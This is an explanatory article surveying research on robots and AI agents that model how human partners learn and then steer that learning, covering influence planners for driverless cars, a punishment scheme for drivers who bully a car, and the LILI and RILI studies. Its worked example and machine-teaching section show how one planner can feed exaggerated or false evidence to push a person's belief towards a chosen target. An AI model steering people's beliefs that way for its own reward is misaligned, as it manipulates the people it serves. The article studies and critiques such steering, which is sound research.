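# Agents that model how people learn and steer how they adapt

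## What it means to steer a partner who is learning

Some robots and other AI agents predict how a human partner will change with experience, and choose their actions to shape that change. A driverless car may merge firmly today so that a commuter who meets it every morning comes to expect this and leaves a gap. A robot arm may exaggerate a quirk in its motion so that a new operator notices it sooner. Many of the founding papers come from research on human-robot interaction and date from 2016 to 2023.

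Researchers in this field call such steering influence. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, by Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, says a robot influences a person when its behaviour leads them to act differently than they otherwise would and its expected reward rises as a result. Reward here is the score the robot's designers built it to maximise. The definition leaves out the person's own interests, so influence can be either teaching or manipulation. Teaching is steering meant to make the learner's beliefs more accurate or the learner better able to act without help. Manipulation is steering that bypasses or subverts a person's own judgement, though accounts differ on whether it must be hidden, intended or harmful.

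### Reaction and adaptation

If a car cuts into a driver's lane and the driver brakes, the driver is reacting to the car's present action by a fixed rule. If the car does the same thing on ten mornings, and on the eleventh the driver speeds up to close the gap, the driver has adapted, because experience has changed the rule. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem this creates for an autonomous car. When the car slows, the driver behind it at first slows too. Having seen it slow for no apparent reason, the driver goes round it the next time, and what the car had learned about slowing drivers down is out of date.

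Planners often use a static human model, in which a person always responds to the same action in the same way. Sagheb and colleagues tested how long such a model holds, using a simulated car that treated every encounter as a separate Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other gives the best response. The car earned reward when the human driver slowed down. Forty-five people online and ten at a steering wheel each met it 36 times, on a highway, at an intersection and in a roundabout. By the last encounter, the online participants passed the car more often than at the start, and the drivers at the wheel drove farther. Those ten had first practised without the car until they scored like experts, so growing skill at the simulator is unlikely to explain their change. Only the online roundabout showed no clear change. Few people yielded there to begin with, perhaps because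 they thought they had the right of way.

Researchers describe what changes inside the person in two ways. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) uses an internal model, which is what a person currently believes about the robot, the task or their own preferences, and acts on. For example, a new operator may think that a robot arm has no inertia, gesture it forward, see it lag, and revise that belief. Xie and colleagues use a latent strategy, which is a partner's plan or style of play, such as "follow the car" or "avoid it", that the agent can't observe and must infer from behaviour. Because an internal model can be right or wrong, a robot can aim to correct it. A latent strategy can only be more or less convenient for the robot, and Tian and colleagues argue that a robot that models only latent strategies could not set out to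 teach. In both approaches, the learning dynamics are the rule by which new observations change the model or the strategy.

### Putting the learner into the state

A Markov decision process, or MDP, describes a problem of choosing actions over time. It has a set of states (where two cars are and how fast they move), a set of actions (steer, brake, accelerate), a rule that gives the chance of each next state after each action, and a reward for each step. Solving an MDP means finding a policy, or a choice of action for every state, that gives the highest expected total reward. The word "Markov" refers to the strong condition that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the cars got there.

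In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent cannot see the whole state. It receives observations that depend on the state, and uses them to update the probability it gives to each possible state. Some actions are therefore worth taking for the information they provide. For example, a car can edge towards the lane line to find out whether the driver behind will brake. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) presented these techniques, which came from operations research, to researchers in artificial intelligence.

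A driver who adapts breaks the Markov condition if the state lists only positions and speeds. On the first and the eleventh morning the state is the same and the merge is the same, yet what follows differs. The remedy is to add the missing item. Write s for the physical state and θ for the person's internal model. Each step then has two updates:

- next s = f(s, robot's action, person's action), where the person's action depends on s and θ
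- next θ = L(θ, what the person has just observed), where L is the learning dynamics

The augmented state (s, θ) satisfies the Markov condition again. The planner can now treat the person's learning as another part of the state that the robot's actions can change, like a car's momentum. It can compare a merge that gains two seconds today with one that gains nothing today but leaves the driver more willing to yield next week.

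Tian and colleagues plan over this pair. In most other work the person's part of the state is hidden, which makes the problem a POMDP or a closely related problem. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent version, and its car tracks two hidden quantities in the driver behind it. The first is how the driver currently weighs progress against safety, which changes fast. The second changes slowly and is how the driver sees the car, on a scale from 0 (assertive) to 1 (defensive); drivers who see it as defensive push ahead.

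If changing the person's internal model leads to more reward, the best policy for the augmented state will change it, even if the planner's goal doesn't mention influence. Tian and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both point to this as a feature of their methods. It also means that a designer who asks only for a finished task may get a robot that changes people's minds while completing it.

Sagheb and colleagues point out that earlier methods, including Xie and colleagues', still rely on a static model because their learning rule is fixed. These methods let the driver's strategy change but hold constant how it changes, and a driver who loses patience with the car may start to respond to it by different rules. Sagheb and colleagues therefore add those rules to the state as another hidden quantity. The same objection could be made against their rule for how the rules change, and each added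 level makes the planning problem harder to solve.

### Rules for how people learn

How the agent steers its partner depends on L, the rule it assumes the partner learns by. Agents in this literature use a few families of rules for L, most of them taken from cognitive science or machine learning.

In Bayesian updating, a person holds several hypotheses, each with a probability. After an observation, they multiply each probability by how likely that hypothesis made the observation, then rescale the results to total 1. For example, a driver might think another car is equally likely to be assertive, merging eight times in ten, or defensive, merging twice in ten. Seeing the car merge once raises the probability that it is assertive from 0.5 to 0.8, and seeing it merge again raises it to 0.94. The rule assumes that the person is considering the right hypotheses and uses all of the evidence. Tian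 and colleagues note that real people may take in only part of an observation, or make estimates that are consistently too high or too low.

Error-correcting rules ask for much less. The person has a single estimate and moves it part of the way towards what they have just seen:

new = old + rate × (observed − old)

Tian and colleagues use the more general gradient form for some of their simulated learners. In this form, the person shifts their internal model in whatever direction would have made the latest observation more probable. The rule doesn't track how certain the person is, so a surprise of a given size shifts the model as much the hundredth time as the first. Mun and colleagues use a rule of this type, with a rate of 0.25, to model how a driver's view of the car changes with its recent merging. Their evidence that drivers learn this way is weak. The simulated drivers in their tests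 learned by the same formula. Real drivers' beliefs can't be observed, so the researchers constructed reference values for them, partly by tying those values to that formula.

A threshold learner corrects errors in the same way but leaves its estimate unchanged when the surprise falls below a set size. When Tian and colleagues had a simulated robot arm teach its operators, the robot stopped intervening once a gradient learner's internal model was nearly correct. It had to keep intervening with a threshold learner, because the last small errors never triggered any learning.

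Unlike all of these learners, the bandit learner is learning their own preferences. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, or arms, with unknown payouts, and the player tries to find the good ones while losing as little as possible on the bad ones. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) uses it to describe someone who does not yet know what they like, such as a person trying out ways to arrange a desk. In each round, the person proposes an arm, and the robot pulls either that arm or another one. The person then experiences the reward, but the robot never sees it, so the person's proposals are its only evidence of what they enjoy. One possible learner usually proposes the arm with the highest average reward so far, but occasionally tries a random one. Another, called win-stay-lose-shift, repeats an arm if it just gave a reward and switches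 if it did not.

Most software that infers preferences assumes that people know what they want and choose it with some noise. Chan and colleagues proved that this assumption can do lasting damage when the person is still learning. If a robot always pulls the arm the person has proposed most often, a few unlucky early results can put the person off a good arm. The robot then settles on the worse arm too, no new evidence arrives, and both may stay with that arm permanently. In simulations of 50 rounds with four arms, a robot with the correct model of a learner who averages past rewards raised that learner's total reward by 2.13, while a robot that assumed the same learner had settled preferences lowered it by 3.95. For four of the five kinds of learner, a robot that assumed settled preferences did worse than no robot.

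The best learners were also not always the easiest to help. Win-stay-lose-shift is a poor strategy for a person playing alone, but each proposal reveals whether the last pull was rewarded, so the robot can work out every reward and in theory play as well as an ideal player. In a variant where the robot goes first and may pull an arm itself or let the person choose, the trained robot began by pulling the arms evenly so that the person could learn about each one. It then observed which arm the person chose, and finally pulled that arm itself. The opening pulls influence the person's learning in a benign way, since they provide true evidence about the person's own tastes. All of the learners were simulated, and Chan and colleagues list the lack of realistic human strategies among the main limits of the work. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller,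 Patten and Vincze, 2021) moved one step closer to real people by making the human partner risk-averse, in a version where rewards are observable.

The last option is to fit the rule to recordings of people as they learn, without assuming a formula. Tian and colleagues did this by training a neural network on people's first attempts at operating a robot arm. The fitted rule may capture habits that no textbook formula includes, but it holds only for the task the data came from.

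### A worked example

For example, a learner might start with an estimate of 0 for a quantity whose true value is 1, and update that estimate using the error-correcting rule with a rate of 0.3.

| Evidence the agent shows | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, … | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 1, … | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, … | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

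In the first row the agent is honest. In the second it exaggerates once, which brings the learner closer to the truth at every step than honesty would. In the third the learner ends up with a false belief and keeps it as long as the agent controls the evidence. A single honest observation would move the learner from 0.50 to 0.65.

One planner can do all three. It takes the learner's rule, a target for the learner's belief and a list of the evidence it may show, then searches for the sequence of evidence that brings the belief to the target. Only the target and the evidence differ between the rows, so the model of the learner can't be used to tell the tutor from the deceiver.

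The benefit of exaggeration depends on modeling the learner's update rule correctly. Showing a 2 first, instead of an honest 1, helps a learner with a rate below two-thirds but hurts a faster one. At a rate of 0.9, the learner jumps to 1.80, whereas an honest first observation would have moved them to 0.90. The case for exaggerating is stronger with a threshold learner, who ignores small surprises. With a rate of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, this learner gets stuck at 0.51 on honest evidence because the remaining gap is only 0.49. A single exaggerated 2 would then move them to 0.96.

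Research on machine teaching, the study of how to choose the best examples for a known learner, reached the same conclusion in general form. In *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) define the teacher's task as finding the set of examples that takes the least effort to provide and still leads the learner, learning in its usual way, to the target. This describes both a geologist who picks rock samples for students and an attacker who sends a spam filter specially written emails until it lets certain spam through. Zhu and colleagues distinguish an honest teacher, who must label every example correctly, from a lying teacher, who may attach any label, and they note that lying may raise ethical questions in education.

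They also give a case in which a true example fails to teach the truth. Their learner estimates the slope of a line but shrinks every estimate towards zero, a common precaution in statistics. Suppose the true slope is 1, the shrinkage weight is 1, and the teacher may show one point, at x = 1. The true point (1, 1) leaves the learner with a slope of 0.5, so the teacher has to show the false point (1, 2) for the learner to reach the correct slope. Defining teaching by the accuracy of the final belief therefore means accepting the false point, while defining it by the honesty of the evidence means dealing with learners like this one.

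All of this assumes that the teacher knows the learner well. *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (2020) says teachers are usually assumed to know the learner's update rule, starting knowledge and learning rate, which it calls unrealistic. Most machine teaching also assumes that the student does not expect to be taught, and Tian and colleagues' operator likewise plans as if the robot exerted no control. A person who suspects an exaggeration may discount it, and the planner's learning rule would then no longer match how the person learns.

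The cases that follow bear on whether people notice that an agent is steering them, whether they accept it, and where useful teaching becomes manipulation.

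## Driverless cars that plan on human drivers yielding

Early planners for driverless cars predicted where nearby vehicles would go and then kept out of their way. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) argued that this makes a car defensive and hard for others to read. This approach also ignores how drivers respond to the car. If the car starts moving into a lane, the driver behind may brake, and a planner that predicts the braking can plan to use a gap that has not opened yet.

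### Planning through the driver's response

The 2016 planner contains a model of the driver. For each path the car might take, it works out the path the modelled driver would choose in reply, and then scores the two together. Write a for the car's path over the next few moments and h for the driver's. The planner solves one maximisation inside another:

- driver's reply: h*(a) = the h that earns the driver the most reward, given a
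- car's choice: a* = the a that earns the car the most reward, given that the driver replies with h*(a)

This is a Stackelberg model with the car as first mover, so the modelled driver takes the car's path as settled.

To improve a candidate path, the planner needs to know how the car's reward would change if the path shifted slightly. Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, write that change as a sum:

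change in the car's reward = direct effect of the shift + effect of the driver's changed reply

A planner that treats other cars as moving obstacles uses only the direct effect. For example, suppose that edging ten centimetres to the left lowers the car's score by 1 point, through added crash risk, if the other driver carries on as before, but that the modelled driver would brake in response, which adds 3 points. The obstacle-avoiding planner calculates a loss of 1 and stays in its lane, while the nested planner calculates a net gain of 2 and edges over.

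The planner needs an estimate of what drivers want in order to predict how they will respond. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) describes the driver's reward as a weighted sum of features that the researchers wrote by hand, such as the distance to lane boundaries and to other cars. They recorded people in a driving simulator and found the weights by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that best explains what people did. The usual version assumes that people are more likely to take paths with higher reward, and picks the weights that make the recorded paths most probable. For instance, a driver who gives up time to keep a wide gap gets a high weight on distance to other cars.

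The optimisation produced several manoeuvres that look like signals, although Sadigh and colleagues had programmed no signals or courtesies into the car. The car merged in front of a driver to slow them down or to reach its own goal sooner. It blocked two lanes so that the driver would move to a third. At an intersection it backed up slightly, and the driver went first. Their user study suggested that the car could also influence real drivers in the ways it planned.

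A later version can learn about the particular driver it meets. The car in Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues' *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018) inches forward at an intersection to see whether the other driver will let it through, then uses the response to update its estimate of that driver's style or attention. This worked significantly better than watching passively. Learning about the driver also matters for safety, because a distracted driver may not brake. In one case Sadigh shows, the car detects that the driver is distracted and does not merge.

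### Drivers who don't simply follow

The Stackelberg model makes two strong assumptions about the driver: that they can foresee the car's whole path, and that they will adapt to it without trying to change it. Fisac and colleagues, three of whom (including Sadigh) co-wrote the 2016 paper, consider the first assumption realistic only for very short plans. A driver can guess where a car will be in half a second, but not several seconds from now.

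Their planner therefore has two layers. The upper layer plans five seconds ahead using a crude model of the two cars' motion, in which the human driver responds to the driverless car's current move at each step and may respond imperfectly. The lower layer plans the next half second in detail and uses the upper layer's results to judge which positions are worth reaching. In simulation, a car with both layers completed an overtaking manoeuvre that a car with only the lower layer abandoned. One version first drove up close behind the other car because it predicted that the driver would change lanes, and went round if the driver stayed put.

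Fisac and colleagues then tested a version in which the lower layer also assumes that the driver will adjust to the car, as the 2016 planner does. In a difficult merge, the car moved left before it had finished passing the other car, and the two collided. They also tried a planner that looked two seconds ahead and assumed that the driver knew its plan. When the simulated driver held a slow, constant speed, the car kept predicting that the driver would accelerate out of the way, and had to brake abruptly. Fisac and colleagues conclude that treating people as pure followers can make a car dangerously aggressive. All of the drivers in these tests were simulated, so the tests show how the planners fail when a driver doesn't cooperate, but not how often real drivers would behave like that.

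Drivers also differ in how willing they are to cooperate. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, describe this with a measure from psychology called Social Value Orientation, an angle φ that sets how much a person cares about someone else's reward:

driver's utility = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other's reward

At 0° the driver cares only about themselves, at 45° they weigh both drivers' interests equally, and at −45° they want to come out ahead of the other driver. For example, if a driver loses 2 points by braking and a merging car gains 5, the driver will brake at any angle between about 22° and 90°. The planner estimates the angle from how the other car moves. Schwarting and colleagues also dropped the leader and follower roles, because who leads is unclear in much of traffic. Their planner instead looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair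 of paths in which each is the best reply to the other.

Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on recordings of 92 merges on a Californian highway. Compared with a model in which cars ignore each other, modeling the merge as a game between purely selfish drivers reduced the prediction error by 5%. Using the best fixed angle for each driver reduced it by 18%, and updating the angle throughout the merge reduced it by 25%. In one merge, the driver behind appeared selfish at first, then cooperative while opening a gap, then selfish again once the other car was in. The angle may therefore describe a driver's current behavior better than their character. The recordings contained only human drivers, and the team tested their autonomous car only in simulation.

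### Whether the effect lasts

None of these planners accounts for a driver who has met the car before. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) first reported the study that showed a Stackelberg car losing its influence across 36 repeated encounters. Each person met the car 12 times in each of the three road settings. Participants watched an animation of the start of each encounter online and chose from a menu whether to yield or try to pass, rather than driving themselves.

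The car's reward was the negative of the driver's speed, minus 10 for a crash, so it gained from any slowing by the driver. It had no destination. Participants scored points for speed and lost 100 points for a crash, and the car assumed in its planning that they would maximise that score. It did not learn from one encounter to the next, unlike agents that track how a partner's strategy changes between rounds.

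| Setting | Online: more passing by the last encounter? | In person: more lane progress by the last encounter? |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | Yes (Z = −4.583, p < .001) | Yes (t(9) = −2.4, p < .05) |
| Intersection | Yes (Z = −3.838, p < .001) | Yes (t(9) = −3.1, p < .05) |
| Roundabout | No clear change (Z = −1.155, p = .248) | Yes (t(9) = −5.6, p < .001) |
| All three | Yes (Z = −5.798, p < .001) | Yes (t(29) = −5.952, p < .001) |

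Lane progress is the distance the person drove before the encounter ended. The pooled in-person test treats 30 pairs of measurements from ten people as independent, so the separate tests for each setting are more reliable. The roundabout gave the weakest result online and the strongest in person. Few people yielded at the online roundabout at the start, so the choice between yielding and passing had little room to change. Measuring distance can detect a driver yielding slightly less each time.

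Sagheb and colleagues attribute the fading to people learning to expect the car's manoeuvres, which it repeated because its model of the driver never changed. Online participants came to ignore the car, and those driving the simulator found ways to avoid it. Because participants had practice sessions, better handling of the simulator is an unlikely cause. But they practised on an empty road, and nobody in the study met a different kind of car for comparison, so some of the change could come from people learning how to score points in traffic generally.

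### An example of how influence fades

Suppose a car starts to merge in front of a driver. The driver earns 10 points for holding speed and 4 for braking, and loses 100 in a crash. If the driver puts the chance of a crash at p, holding speed earns 10 − 100p points on average. This is less than the 4 points for braking when p is above 0.06, so the driver yields only while they put the chance of a crash above 6%.

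The modeled driver in a Stackelberg planner has no such doubt and treats the car's path as fixed. Holding speed would then mean a certain crash and a score of −90, so braking is always better. But a real car will back off if the driver doesn't yield, at least if its designers care about safety. Each time a real driver sees this, their estimate of the risk falls. In the table, the estimate starts at 15% and falls by a quarter each time, following the error-correcting rule with a rate of 0.25.

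| Times the driver has seen the car back off | Estimated crash risk | Average value of holding speed | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0% | −5.0 | Brake |
| 1 | 11.3% | −1.3 | Brake |
| 2 | 8.4% | 1.6 | Brake |
| 3 | 6.3% | 3.7 | Brake |
| 4 | 4.7% | 5.3 | Hold speed |
| 5 | 3.6% | 6.4 | Hold speed |

A driver who always brakes promptly never finds out that the car backs off. They might learn it by braking late once, or by watching the car give way to someone else. After seeing this four times, they hold speed by choice, and every later encounter confirms that this is safe. The car's influence over this driver can therefore look steady for a while and then disappear quickly.

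Regaining that influence safely is hard. Under this learning rule, the driver's estimate tends towards the true rate at which holding speed leads to a crash. To keep that estimate above 6%, the car would have to let more than 6 in 100 of these standoffs end in a crash, or in something the driver counts as one. Sagheb and colleagues propose making the car harder to predict. The car could also impose a penalty that it can carry out safely, such as a delay.

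### Delaying drivers who bully the car

*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tested delay in an online game. A participant's car and a self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and whichever started closer had the right of way. Participants earned 13 cents a round, minus one cent for every two seconds they took to cross. They could "bully" the self-driving car by driving onto the bridge when it had the right of way, which forced it to reverse. Blocking it until time ran out also counted as bullying.

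For the 18 people in the control group, the car was always cautious and backed off to avoid a collision. For the other 37, the car started each round with the same cautious policy if the participant had respected the right of way in the previous round. If they had bullied it, the car drove onto the bridge and blocked them for about 18 seconds before it finished crossing.

The researchers computed the blocking policy as a "Stackelberg punishment", which is the policy that earns the car the most while ensuring that the other driver can't earn more than a set cap, here 2 cents, even with their best reply. Without a cap, the car's most profitable policy was to bully the driver by taking the bridge first every time. The harshest punishment would have been to block the driver forever. The capped policy limits the driver's gain while wasting as little of the car's time as possible.

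About 15% of each group never bullied the car, and Cooper and colleagues left them out of the main comparison. All 16 remaining people in the control group bullied it more than once. In the punished group, 14 of 31 stopped after the first time (p = 0.0016), and most of the other 17 soon stopped as well. People in the control group also quickly learned to exploit the cautious car, which one participant described as "completely submissive". Only 32% of that group called their own driving fair, while 91% called the car's driving fair, so most of them took advantage of the car without believing they were in the right.

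Experience with the car weakened its influence on people in Sagheb and colleagues' study but strengthened it in Cooper and colleagues' study, because there the car's next action depended on how the person had just behaved. It is unclear how much of the effect came from the delay, because the car also honked while a participant was bullying it and throughout the punishment round, and no group had the delay without the horn. Participants' comments mostly mentioned the delay, but Cooper and colleagues found that without the horn people did not understand why the car acted as it did.

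The method would also be difficult to use in real traffic. The car has to recognise a driver it has met before, or punish them on the spot. Blocking a road for 18 seconds delays the car's own passengers and everyone behind them. Even the simplified bridge game, with four positions for each car, had more than 2.6 million decision points and outcomes to search. Cooper and colleagues say that the algorithm must become much more efficient before it can handle more complex situations.

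### Robotaxis on real roads

Drivers in several American cities can now learn from repeated encounters with robotaxis. They may learn faster when a whole fleet runs the same software, since what a driver learns from one car applies to the next. Recent evidence on whether drivers are learning this way is indirect. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined crash reports from the robotaxi company Waymo for August 2025 to March 2026. It found 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo had stopped at a sign or a light. When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious.

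Half of the rear-end crashes happened where any car would have stopped, so they are weak evidence of what drivers expect of a Waymo in particular. The reports also don't follow the same drivers over time, which a test of adaptation would need to do. One report describes an SUV driver who, apparently on purpose, cut off a Waymo, waited for it to stop, and reversed into it twice.

There is clearer evidence that pedestrians exploit the cars' caution. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes people in San Francisco who stand in front of Waymos because they know the cars will not move while someone is close. In January 2026, a man trapped three passengers for six minutes while he punched the windows, and the car drove off only when he stepped far enough away. These are anecdotes about hostile pedestrians, and commuters may behave differently. SFist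 also reports that Waymo's software has become somewhat more assertive since the cars first appeared in the city, so a driver who learned two years ago that a Waymo always gives way may now be wrong.

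## Robots that learn how a partner's strategy changes between rounds

The Stackelberg planners for driverless cars treat every encounter as the first. In 2020, Xie and colleagues introduced LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent), a method that learns from experience how a partner's behaviour in one encounter depends on what happened in the one before. It uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and gradually shifts towards those that bring more reward. The designers don't need to know what the partner wants.

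LILI divides time into rounds, such as single shots in air hockey. The partner keeps one latent strategy for the whole round, then may change it before the next in response to what the robot just did.

### How LILI works

LILI trains three neural networks together:

- The encoder takes the robot's record of the last round (its states, actions and rewards) and outputs eight numbers, called z. These are its prediction of the partner's strategy in the round about to start.
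- The decoder takes z, along with the robot's state and action at some moment in the new round, and predicts the robot's next state and reward.
- The policy takes the robot's current state and z, and chooses the robot's next action.

After each round, the robot compares the decoder's predictions with what happened and adjusts both the encoder and the decoder to reduce the error. LILI therefore doesn't need labels. Suppose an air hockey player always shoots away from where the robot last blocked. The decoder can't predict whether moving the paddle left will earn a reward unless z contains information about where the next shot will go. The encoder therefore learns to include that information in z, even though nobody has told the robot what the player's strategies are or how many there are.

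The policy learns to maximise reward over many rounds:

total = reward in round 1 + γ × reward in round 2 + γ² × reward in round 3 + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rounds count for less. The robot's actions in round 1 affect the partner's strategy in round 2, and therefore the second term of the sum. If some of the partner's strategies are better for the robot than others, the policy with the highest total will steer the partner towards the better ones.

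### Why prediction alone doesn't steer

Xie and colleagues also built "LILI (no influence)", a version that maximises reward in the current round only. It has the same encoder, so it can predict the partner's next strategy, but it doesn't use the prediction to steer the partner.

Their air hockey experiment shows why. A robot arm called the striker shot at the learning robot, and chose each new aim from its last aim and where the puck had ended up relative to the blocking robot:

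| Striker's last aim | Next aim if the puck ended to the robot's left | Next aim if it ended to the robot's right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Middle | Right |
| Middle | Left | Right |
| Right | Middle | Left |

The robot earned 1 point for blocking a shot, or 2 if the shot was on the left. Suppose the striker has just shot down the middle. The robot can block with the left or right side of its paddle and earn 1 point either way. If it uses the left side, the next shot goes left, where a block earns 2 points; otherwise the next shot goes right, where a block earns 1. A robot that counts only the current round has no basis for choosing between the two sides. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a robot that also counts the next round scores the left side at 2.8 and the right at 1.9, so it blocks with the left.

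In the experiment, the striker aimed equally often in all three directions against the one-round version, but aimed left 41% of the time against full LILI. The striker never aimed left twice in a row, so no robot could have made it aim left more than 50% of the time. After a small penalty for distance from the puck, full LILI earned an average of 1.15 points a round and the one-round version earned 1.0.

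### Tests with simulated, robotic and human partners

Xie and colleagues compared LILI with several other learning methods. One was soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning method with no model of the partner. Another, LILAC, infers the partner's hidden strategy but assumes that the robot has no effect on how that strategy changes. An "oracle" that could see the partner's strategy gave a rough upper limit on performance.

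In a simulated chase, the robot had to reach a hidden target on a circle. The target moved about 11 degrees clockwise if the robot had ended the last round inside the circle, and the same distance anticlockwise if it had ended outside. LILAC went to the centre as a safe choice. The one-round version of LILI went straight to the target each time, regardless of where the target would move next. Full LILI deliberately stopped short of the target or overshot it, which kept the target close to the robot's starting point. Its final score was −0.72, compared with −0.54 for the oracle and −5.05 for SAC.

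The other simulations involved landing a spacecraft and overtaking a car that changed lanes. In these, all of the partner's strategies were equally good for the robot, so it had nothing to gain from influencing the partner, and the two versions of LILI performed the same. The evidence that LILI influences its partner therefore comes from the chase and the air hockey.

LILI performed well when the target's movements were noisy, but less well when they depended on a longer history. Its score fell to −1.74 when the target responded to the last five rounds, and to −4.49, little better than SAC's score, when the target responded to the last eleven. Xie and colleagues expect people to rely on only a few recent rounds, but did not test this.

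Against the robotic striker, LILI blocked 91% of shots. SAC blocked 44%, mostly by guarding one half of the table, and random movement blocked 18%. One human expert then took 40 shots at each of the trained SAC and LILI robots, aiming away from the last block as the striker had. SAC blocked 18 and LILI blocked 29. This test used the one-round version of LILI, so it shows that LILI could predict a person but not that it could steer one.

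Full LILI was too brittle to play against people. It had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, and it missed more often when a person's shot was slightly off. It may have learned this because the striker's rule let it control the next shot only by blocking off-centre. Xie and colleagues had planned a study with at least ten people, but pandemic restrictions limited their access to the laboratory.

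### Partners who follow different rules

LILI assumes that every partner updates their strategy by the same rule. Suppose the robot in the chase ends a round outside the circle and the target then moves clockwise. The target might always move clockwise, or only when the robot ends outside. A second round in which the robot ends inside the circle could show which rule the target follows, but LILI's encoder takes only one round as input at a time.

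*RILI* (Robustly Influencing Latent Intent; Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) gave the encoder the last four rounds so that it could infer which rule the current partner was following. During training, the robot practised with several simulated partners who followed different rules, and a new partner could take over without warning.

Retraining all of RILI for each new person would take too long, so a faster version, RILI-Transfer, keeps updating the encoder and decoder but freezes the policy. Before each round, it takes a set of movements it used with earlier partners, predicts how much reward each would earn with the new partner, and carries out the one with the highest prediction.

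*Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2023) splits the encoder in two. One part summarises each round as a strategy, and the other takes the last four strategies and summarises the rule that connects them. Another network uses both summaries to predict the partner's next strategy and estimate how uncertain that prediction is. The policy uses all of these outputs, so the robot can choose a safer action when the prediction is uncertain.

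One test of RILI used a version of the chase where the target's rule changed about 300 times in 30,000 rounds. RILI matched the oracle. LILI did no better than SAC, and neither did SILI, a variant of LILI that rewards the robot for keeping its partner's strategy stable. RILI still performed well with the first five partners it had met. In a simpler chase with four rules, RILI's score dropped when the target changed its rule after one round in five instead of one in a hundred.

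Parekh and Losey also derived a limit on how badly a trained robot should do with partners it hasn't met. Costs run from 0 to 1, N is the number of partners it has trained with, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails:

average cost with new partners ≤ average cost with known partners + √[(KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N]

KL measures how far training has moved the robot's estimates from its starting assumptions. Even if KL were zero, the margin at 95% confidence would be 0.49 after 10 partners, 0.26 after 40 and 0.06 after 1,000, so the guarantee is weak until the robot has met many partners. The guarantee also assumes that new partners come from the same population as the old ones, so it doesn't cover a robot that trains with simulated people and then meets real ones.

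### RILI's studies with people

In the 2022 study, a robot arm pushed four coloured blocks different distances across a table, and a person stacked them into a tower. The robot earned reward for each block that matched a target order, which the 18 participants never learned. Parekh and colleagues worried that everyone would build from the bottom up, so they told six people to build from the top down, six from the middle out and six from the ends in. Each person built 35 towers with either RILI-Transfer or SILI.

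RILI-Transfer learned to space the blocks so that people would pick them up in a useful order. It earned more reward than SILI over the last five towers (p < .001), including with people who built from the ends in, a rule absent from its training. SILI often left all four blocks at a similar distance, and people then stacked them roughly at random.

This is good evidence that a robot can learn how a person responds to it and use that to increase its reward. It is weaker evidence about how people adapt, because the participants followed a rule the researchers gave them. RILI-Transfer also chose each movement based only on its predicted reward in the next round, so the study didn't test whether maximizing total reward over many rounds leads a robot to steer people.

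Parekh and Losey's game of tag came closer to testing that. Each of 22 people hid on the edge of an on-screen circle while a virtual robot tried to reach them. The robot started untrained and kept learning from one player to the next, for 15,000 rounds with each method. Players chose their own ways of escaping. They could move at most a quarter of the way round the circle at a time, because in earlier trials everyone had fled to the opposite side. RILI caught people 37% more often than LILI.

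The robot started each round in the upper half of the circle, so it gained when people hid there. Over the last 1,000 rounds, people hid in the upper half significantly more often with RILI than with LILI. This is the most direct evidence that either method steers people across rounds, but it rests on very few people. If the players shared the rounds about equally, each played around 680, so the last 1,000 came from about two people. The reported test statistics are also too large to come from comparing 22 people's averages, so the tests must have counted individual rounds, which overstates how certain the results are.

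Their last study tested how quickly a robot could adapt after practising with simulated partners. Eleven people each played 30 rounds with RILI and 30 with LILI. In each round the person chose one of five coloured blocks and the robot, which couldn't see the choice, tried to pick the same one. LILI picked the middle block, which is never far from the right answer, 87% of the time, although people picked it in only 34% of those rounds. RILI used all five blocks and matched people more often than LILI did, except for one person who seems to have followed a different rule with each robot. The robot also earned a bonus when people chose the block on their right, but Parekh and Losey analysed how well it matched people's choices, not whether it changed them.

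Neither team reported questionnaire answers, so it is unknown whether the tower builders realised that the robot was arranging the blocks to get a particular tower, or whether they would have minded.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, tested LILI in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks had to agree on one of three recipes without communicating. LILI and the other existing methods had trained with partners that never adapted, and they succeeded about 95% of the time with such partners. LILI's success rate was 44% with simulated partners that adapted to it, and rose to 68% after it trained with adaptive partners instead.

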